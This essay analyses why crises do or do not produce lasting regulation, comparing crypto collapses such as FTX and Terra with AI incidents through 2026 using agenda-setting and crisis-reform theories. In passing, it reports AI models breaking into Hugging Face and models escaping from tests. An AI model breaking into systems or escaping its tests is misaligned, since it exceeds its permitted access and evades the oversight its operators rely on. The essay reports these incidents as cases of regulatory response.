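The best-known theory comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, whose 1984 book has more than 30,000 citations according to *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis). Kingdon thought that problems, solutions and politics develop mostly separately. The public becomes aware of a problem. Experts have been refining proposals, sometimes for years. Elections and changes in public mood alter what politicians want. A new policy becomes likely when all three come together for a short time, which he called a policy window. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) explains that a crisis can open a window, and so can a "policy entrepreneur", someone who promotes a particular idea.

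After a crisis, attention soon moves to something else, so there is rarely time to design a law from scratch. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) write that many opportunities for policy change arise but most pass before anyone can use them. The theory predicts that an incident will change the law only where somebody has already worked out a proposal and politicians have a reason to pass it.

The European Union fits this well, since its negotiators had agreed on most of their crypto law in June 2022, a little over four months before FTX failed. The United States fits less well. In November 2022 the Senate already had a bill on customers' assets, but it died, partly because Sam Bankman-Fried had backed it. Kingdon's theory can attribute this to the wrong politics, but it could also have explained the bill passing. DeLeo and colleagues report a common complaint that researchers apply the theory loosely.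 A review of more than 300 articles found that they used the same terms without shared definitions.

Signé describes a more exact version of the theory, by the political scientist Nicole Herweg and colleagues, with one window for getting a proposal onto the agenda and another for adopting it. Party numbers and veto powers matter most in the second window. The Clarity Act easily got onto the agenda, since the House passed it and senators negotiated over it for months. It then fell 11 votes short in the Senate, and more public attention to crypto would probably not have won those votes.

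Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as focusing events, sudden calamities that make people and officials pay attention to a problem. Birkland found that anger over the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill law, whereas the Three Mile Island accident led to less change because the two sides in the nuclear debate were already far apart. More damage and news coverage bring more attention, but the politics of each field affect what officials do with it.

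According to Signé, Birkland's work suggests that an event is more likely to matter under three conditions: the public already cares about the subject, the causes and harms are clear, and organised groups are ready to act. The deaths of teenagers who had confided in chatbots met most of these conditions. The victims were named, a parent testified in California, and the state had a law within 20 months of Sewell Setzer's death, although people still dispute how far the chatbot caused his death. The Hugging Face break-in had clearer causes but no injured members of the public to campaign for a law.

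A focusing event can also draw attention away from other risks, so an overreaction can do damage outside the field it restricts. The Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland* page summarises his finding that the American government's focus on terrorism after September 2001 helped to erode its ability to handle other disasters, as became clear when Hurricane Katrina struck four years later.

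### Are crisis laws careless, or the only reforms that can pass?

In *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, Yale law professor Roberta Romano argues that American financial laws follow an "iron law". In her account, Congress acts in a crisis, when little information is available, so it picks ready-made solutions that often suit the problem badly. The laws contain mistakes because financial markets keep changing in ways that nobody can foresee. The mistakes then stay because the American system of government offers so many chances to block a repeal.

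Each step has a plausible motive. Romano (2024), in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, reasons that legislators who want to be re-elected have to act while voters are frightened, even if they can't yet know what would help. Once a law has passed, the firms that have paid to comply with it lose interest in repeal. Large banks can spread the cost over more business than small ones, and newcomers have to pay it before they earn anything. Romano cites Lloyd Blankfein, then head of Goldman Sachs, who said in 2015 that burdensome regulation "acts as a bit of a moat around our business".

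She tested the first step on 25 important banking laws passed between 1927 and 2010. Ten of them came during one of three financial crises or within two years of its end. Her regression figures correspond to an important banking law in 10 of the 21 crisis-period years (48 percent) and in 12 of the other 63 (19 percent). The difference is large, but it rests on three crises, and the savings and loan crisis alone accounts for ten of the 21 years. Another of her tests, which finds that the crisis laws bunch together in time, is much weaker because she defined them as the laws passed in those periods.

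Romano also found that crisis laws contain more regulation than other laws and that more regulation follows them, though one of the three crises had much less effect. According to the International Center for Law & Economics, she added in a later paper that these laws often pass without a hearing. As she acknowledges, none of this proves that they are bad laws, because a crisis can do lasting economic damage and a rule that prevents one may be worth a high cost.

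Others doubt that crises are so important. Conti-Brown and Ohlrogge (2022), in *Financial Crises and Legislation*, ranked laws by importance with a method like the one search engines use for web pages. They found that the link with crises is strong for securities laws but far weaker for banking laws. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) examines seven major laws, from the Federal Reserve Act of 1913 to the pandemic relief of 2020. A close election, a large bank merger and a pandemic led to laws just as financial crises did, and the ready-made ideas usually changed a great deal before they passed. The paper concludes that nobody can predict which events will produce a law, which would make the response to AI failures hard to forecast.

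Like Romano, John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, accepts that reform follows crashes, but he draws the opposite lesson. Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, argues that investors are scattered and badly organised, so a small, well-funded industry beats them in ordinary times. A crisis makes it worthwhile for a politician to organise them, and reform passes. On his account, reformers who waited for calmer times would get nothing.

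Their victory doesn't last, however. The public loses interest, the industry regains its advantage, and agencies write weak rules and enforce them half-heartedly. Eventually Congress cuts the law back. Coffee calls this cycle the Regulatory Sine Curve. Coffee (2018) found it again after the financial crisis, with American policy moving almost entirely towards deregulation since 2012.

Romano predicts that rules made after a crisis will last, and Coffee predicts that they will fade. In crypto, which of them was right depended on the legal form of the response. Japan's custody law and New York's licence are still in force. The SEC's lawsuits and the FDIC's letters disappeared within months of a change of government, after the industry had spent heavily on the 2024 elections, much as Coffee would expect. Romano also forecast a hasty law, but Congress had passed nothing in response to FTX by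 November 2024, when her two-year limit ran out. This isn't a fair counterexample, because she studied banking crises that harmed the whole economy, and FTX's failure stayed mostly inside crypto. The AI incidents of 2026 were also much smaller than a banking crisis, so her theory gives little reason to expect a sweeping law after those either.

The two scholars would also disagree about remedies. According to The Regulatory Review, Romano wants crisis laws to be reviewed after five or six years and to expire unless Congress renews them. That would get rid of mistakes, but on Coffee's account it would also give the industry a scheduled chance to block renewal when almost nobody else was paying attention.

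### Villains, victims and repeated failures

Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) compare countries as well as laws in *Policy Shock*, a collection of ten case studies on offshore oil, nuclear power and finance. They find responses ranging from cosmetic changes that hide inaction to tighter standards and reorganised agencies. In the concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk* (2017), the editors name disasters that may have changed little, including American mass shootings and Hurricane Sandy. They also name a major reform that no crisis prompted, the American programme against acid rain.

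In *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (2014), Edward Balleisen, a historian at Duke University, lists factors that separate significant change from cosmetic change. They include the severity of the harm, identifiable villains and victims, reforms that the government had already tried to pass, and repeated events. He adds "proximity", meaning whether people think the same thing could happen to them. Similar technology or institutions matter more here than physical distance. This explains why American banks checked their own agents after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, even though Hugging Face is not a bank. It also explains why Cruise's collision did so little harm to Waymo, whose record gave regulators no reason to think it had the same fault.

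Repeated thefts mattered in Japan, where parliament ordered exchanges to keep coins offline only after the second one exposed a gap in the first law. Balleisen also warns that regulatory change after a crisis often takes a decade or more. Japan's strict storage rule came six years after the Mt. Gox bankruptcy. The United States is only four years past FTX, so an exchange law could still come, and it is far too early to say that the AI incidents of 2026 have had no lasting effect on the law.

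The book's main recommendation is a permanent agency that investigates crises, like the National Transportation Safety Board, which examines American plane crashes. That board also investigated the Uber death in Tempe and published what the car's software had done, while the criminal case concentrated on the driver. Crypto has no such body. Australia used a one-off review for the Medicare breach and has not published it. Published findings would help in writing remedies that address what went wrong, and would make unsuitable remedies harder to defend.

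### The cases side by side

The table uses five features that these theories suggest looking for in each case: someone to blame, a supervisor with power to stop the activity, organisations' ability to drop it without damaging their main business, a specific remedy, and organised interests.

| Case | Someone to blame | Supervisor who can stop it | Easy to drop | Specific remedy | Organised interests | What followed |
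|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange thefts in Japan | Thieves and careless exchanges | Yes, from 2017 | No | Yes, offline storage | Exchanges, weakened by the thefts | Lasting rule |
| FTX and other US exchanges | Yes, its founder | Only by suing | No | Yes, separate customers' assets | Strong industry, scattered customers | Convictions, lawsuits later dropped, no exchange law |
| Terra and US stablecoins | Yes, its founder | Mostly not | No | Yes, full reserves | Strong industry, wary banks | Law in 2025, not yet fully in force |
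| Crypto services at US banks | Crypto firms, not the banks | Yes | Yes | No | Crypto industry, few small banks | Pause of up to three years |
| Cruise's robotaxis | Yes, the firm | Yes | Yes, for GM | Partly | Robotaxi firms, some city officials | One firm halted |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Yes, the firm | Yes | Yes, for most users | Yes, notices and age checks | Few | Four-week stop |
| Robodebt | Yes, the government | Only the courts | Yes | Yes, stop averaging incomes | Weak | Ended after three years |
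| Sepsis alerts | The supplier | No | Yes | Partly, retrain the model | None | One hospital stopped |
| AI in schools, 2026 | Nobody | Yes, the district | Yes | No | Parents and teachers against technology firms | One-year moratoriums |
| Companion chatbots | The firms, though they dispute it | Only by suing | Partly | Partly | Parents against companies | Narrow laws, untested |
| Banks' own AI agents | OpenAI, not the banks | Yes | No | Partly, limits on access | Banks and the administration in favour | Tighter controls |
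| Medicare breach | The firm, but no person | No | No | Yes, a reporting deadline | Few opponents of reporting | Law planned for 2027 |
| Hugging Face and US rules | The firm, but no person | No | No | Partly | Strong on both sides | Voluntary accord |

The clearest pattern is that supervisors stopped activities that were easy to drop. They did so in all four cases where they had power over such an activity: crypto at banks, Cruise, ChatGPT in Italy and AI in schools. In the two cases where they had power over part of a firm's main business, Japan's exchanges and banks' AI agents, they demanded improvements and let most firms continue. This makes sense for supervisors, because hardly anyone complains if they stop a bitcoin app that has handled 80 trades, but customers lose money the same day if they stop a bank's fraud checks.

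How long a stop lasted depended on what the regulator required before lifting it. Italy's regulator listed the changes OpenAI had to make, and ChatGPT was back in four weeks. California also told Cruise what it would need to do, but proving that a driverless car is safe takes much longer than adding a notice to a website, and GM gave up before Cruise had done it. The FDIC never decided what would satisfy it, so it had no basis for approving any version of the activity and ending its pause.

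Blame affected how many organisations a stop covered. Italy and California each identified a firm at fault and stopped only that firm. The paused banks had not caused a crypto failure, and no single AI company was responsible for the schools' worries, so those restrictions covered everyone. Having someone to blame therefore seems to protect the rest of the industry, which may be why crypto companies were so willing to condemn Bankman-Fried.

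Lasting rules appeared where there was both a specific remedy and a supervisor who could check it. Japan had both by 2018. After FTX, the United States had the remedy, a simple rule on customers' assets, since almost nobody defends secretly lending out customers' coins. But it had no federal supervisor with clear power over exchanges. A law had to choose between the SEC and the CFTC, and the choice mattered a great deal to the industry. The Clarity Act tied the rule on customers' assets to several largely unrelated disputes, and the rule failed with the rest of the bill. Stablecoin legislation did better because it was narrower and could give the job largely to existing bank supervisors.

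No case meets the full test for capture, because nobody has proved that the public lost. The suspicious ones are the dropped SEC cases and the softening of New York's AI law. In both, an organised industry faced a scattered public, and officials could change the response without a long public fight. When both sides were organised, as banks and exchanges were over stablecoin rewards, the usual result was deadlock. Coffee's theory explains the first situation well but explains the second less fully.

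Little changed where there was neither a supervisor nor an organised group of victims. Hundreds of hospitals kept the sepsis alerts, and Robodebt continued for almost three years after newspapers exposed it.

### The cases that do not fit

FTX is the biggest exception. The collapse had a villain, about $11 billion in losses, an easily understood remedy and a bill ready in the Senate. Nearly every item on Balleisen's list was present, and Congress still passed no exchange law. Bankman-Fried's support for the bill explains part of this, but a theory that depends on such an unusual fact is not much use for forecasting.

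Both broad stops in the table began without a public failure, which is an even bigger problem for the idea that incidents cause halts. The FDIC sent its first pause letter two months before Terra collapsed, and the school moratoriums of 2026 followed a campaign by parents, not a particular accident. The five features seem to explain what a supervisor can do once it is worried, but they don't explain why it became worried.

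South Korea passed a law after Terra collapsed, as theories of crisis reform predict, but its rules on storage and market manipulation did not address how Terra failed. The law looks like an example of the ready-made solutions Romano describes. The EU's law began with Facebook's plan for a currency rather than with a failure. Firms can also cut back on an activity without an order from a supervisor, if it is easy to drop and they have legal worries of their own, as large banks did when they restricted ChatGPT in 2023.

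### How far the comparison can be trusted

Five yes-or-no features make 32 combinations, but the table has only 13 cases, so most combinations never occur. The table therefore can't show, for example, whether a specific remedy would have shortened a stop in an activity that firms could not easily drop. The four-out-of-four result is also weak evidence, because if supervisors stopped activities half the time regardless of the features, all four cases would end in a stop about one time in sixteen.

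The entries also involve judgement, and knowing the result can easily change that judgement. Offline storage looks like a specific remedy partly because it later worked. A fairer test would be to fill in the first six columns for future AI incidents before the response is known.

The cases also aren't independent. Terra, Celsius and FTX all failed in the same market slump, and the Biden administration handled most of the American response to all three.

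The claim is about visible failures, so choosing visible cases is only a limited problem. But failures often become visible because of the response. A hospital that quietly fixes a faulty model doesn't make the news, but one that a regulator orders to stop using it probably does, so stops look more common than they are. Confidential supervision has the opposite effect because it hides stops, as the FDIC's letters show. Nobody knows which effect is larger. *Policy Shock* has a related limit because it selects cases in which some regulatory change usually followed.

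#### Interest rates

The Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero in March 2022 to more than 5 percent by the middle of 2023. Higher rates would have hurt crypto even if every exchange had been honest, because savers could again earn a decent return on safe investments. So some of the fall in household crypto use was due to interest rates rather than scandals. Higher rates also reduce the price of existing bonds, which is why Silvergate lost so much when it had to sell its securities quickly.

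Interest rates also helped shape the lobbying. The stablecoin issuer in the earlier example earned $40,000 a year on its reserves at 4 percent. At about 0.05 percent, the rate on short-term government debt in 2021, it would have earned $500. Banks and exchanges would hardly have fought over rewards funded by so little income.

#### The 2024 election

Most of the American reversals came within months of President Trump's return to office. If he had lost, the SEC might still be suing the exchanges, and the response to the same failures would look durable. A different election result could therefore have changed several outcomes in the table.

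Crypto regulation would probably have loosened somewhat whoever won the 2024 election. Trump had said in 2021 that bitcoin seemed like a scam, but he changed his position as the industry became a source of money and votes. The industry had organised largely because the SEC was suing it. Opinion in Congress was also shifting before the election. In May 2024 the Senate voted 60 to 38, with some Democrats in favour, to cancel the SEC's accounting guidance on crypto custody, but President Biden vetoed the measure.

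#### Reversal as evidence of error

A reversal after a change of power doesn't by itself prove that a policy was a mistake. Criticism from independent officials before the change is better evidence. The FDIC's inspector general criticised the open-ended pause in 2023, when the officials who had begun it were still in charge. By contrast, judges had let most of the SEC's cases against exchanges continue, although an appeals court also faulted the agency for the way it had refused to write rules. There is therefore stronger evidence that the pause was an overreaction than that the lawsuits were, although the same administration ended both.

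### How AI differs, and which way each difference points

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. She found that a comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it can teach us why a policy would not transfer. Five differences between crypto and AI change what we would predict from the table.

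**AI is part of many ordinary tasks.** Hatz describes AI as a general-purpose technology. A bank could choose whether to offer bitcoin trading, but it may use AI for fraud checks, software, customer service and loan documents, sometimes inside products it bought for other reasons. Stopping all AI use across an organisation would be slow and expensive, so it is less likely than a complete stop was for crypto. A stop is more likely for single uses that are easy to remove, as schools showed in 2026. A hospital, for example, could drop an AI tool for answering patients' messages without closing a ward.

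**Companies that adopt AI gain more from it than crypto's adopters did.** About 125,000 people at JPMorgan were using its AI portal every day by September 2025, whereas one of the banks in the FDIC's files had a bitcoin service with 80 trades. Many people would notice if the portal disappeared, though daily use doesn't prove that the bank makes money from AI. This suggests that halts are less likely for AI. Banks, hospitals and software companies would also join AI developers in opposing a ban. Crypto companies had few such powerful allies in 2022, so industry influence on the rules is a greater danger for AI.

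**AI has fewer suppliers than crypto.** A handful of companies make the leading models, so one fault or order can affect thousands of organisations at once. When the US government restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, every customer lost them for two weeks. On a smaller scale, several small banks lost their bitcoin services in 2023 when an outside firm ended its contracts. AI is therefore more exposed than crypto to sudden, wide interruptions. These interruptions are likely to be short, because many customers would press for the service to return and some could switch to a competitor or to a model they run themselves.

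Having few suppliers also makes lobbying easier. Signé cites research that calls large technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs" because they help to define the problem, offer the solution and pay for the politics. He also cites a study by the political scientist Daniel Schiff, which found that public attention to AI on social media influenced Congress when it was about the economy but not when it was about ethics. If that still holds, incidents that threaten jobs or raise electricity bills will influence legislators more than incidents in which models escape from tests.

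**There may be no culprit.** If nobody lied or meant any harm, the public doesn't get a trial that seems to settle the matter. Balleisen's list suggests that the response is weaker when there is no villain, while the table suggests that any response that does come will cover more firms. Together they predict long periods of little change with an occasional broad restriction. Australia's proposed crime of failing to prevent harm would change this by giving prosecutors a company to charge.

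**Some harm cannot be repaid.** FTX's customers eventually received more dollars than they were owed at bankruptcy, which probably made people less angry and so weakened the case for a new law. No bankruptcy estate could make up for deaths or a hospital network shutdown that an AI system had helped cause. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) also considers whether AI developers could pay for a catastrophe. If a company worth $100 billion causes $500 billion of damage, it can lose only $100 billion, so the threat of lawsuits gives it too little reason to be careful.

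Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, adds that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the reputation of the whole industry. Suppose a disaster at any one of five developers would cost each of them $20 billion in lost business. Each has reason to spend only enough on prevention to protect its own $20 billion, although its caution would help protect all $100 billion. He proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophes, ideally through an insurer that the developers jointly own and that monitors their behavior. American utilities did something comparable within nine months of the Three Mile Island accident, when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants.

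Irreparable harm would probably bring a stronger and longer-lasting response than anything in the crypto record, and of the differences between crypto and AI, it is the most likely to overturn the other conclusions. Even a useful technology can be shut down. Germany's reactors were supplying more than a fifth of its electricity when the Fukushima accident led the government to begin closing them, although they were hard to replace and had not caused the accident. Wiener (2014) notes in *Recalibrating Risk* that an accident can seem more scandalous in a safer society, because people judge it against what they are used to. If AI systems work reliably for years in hospitals and power grids, the first deadly failure may cause more alarm than the same failure would today, when people still expect the systems to make mistakes.
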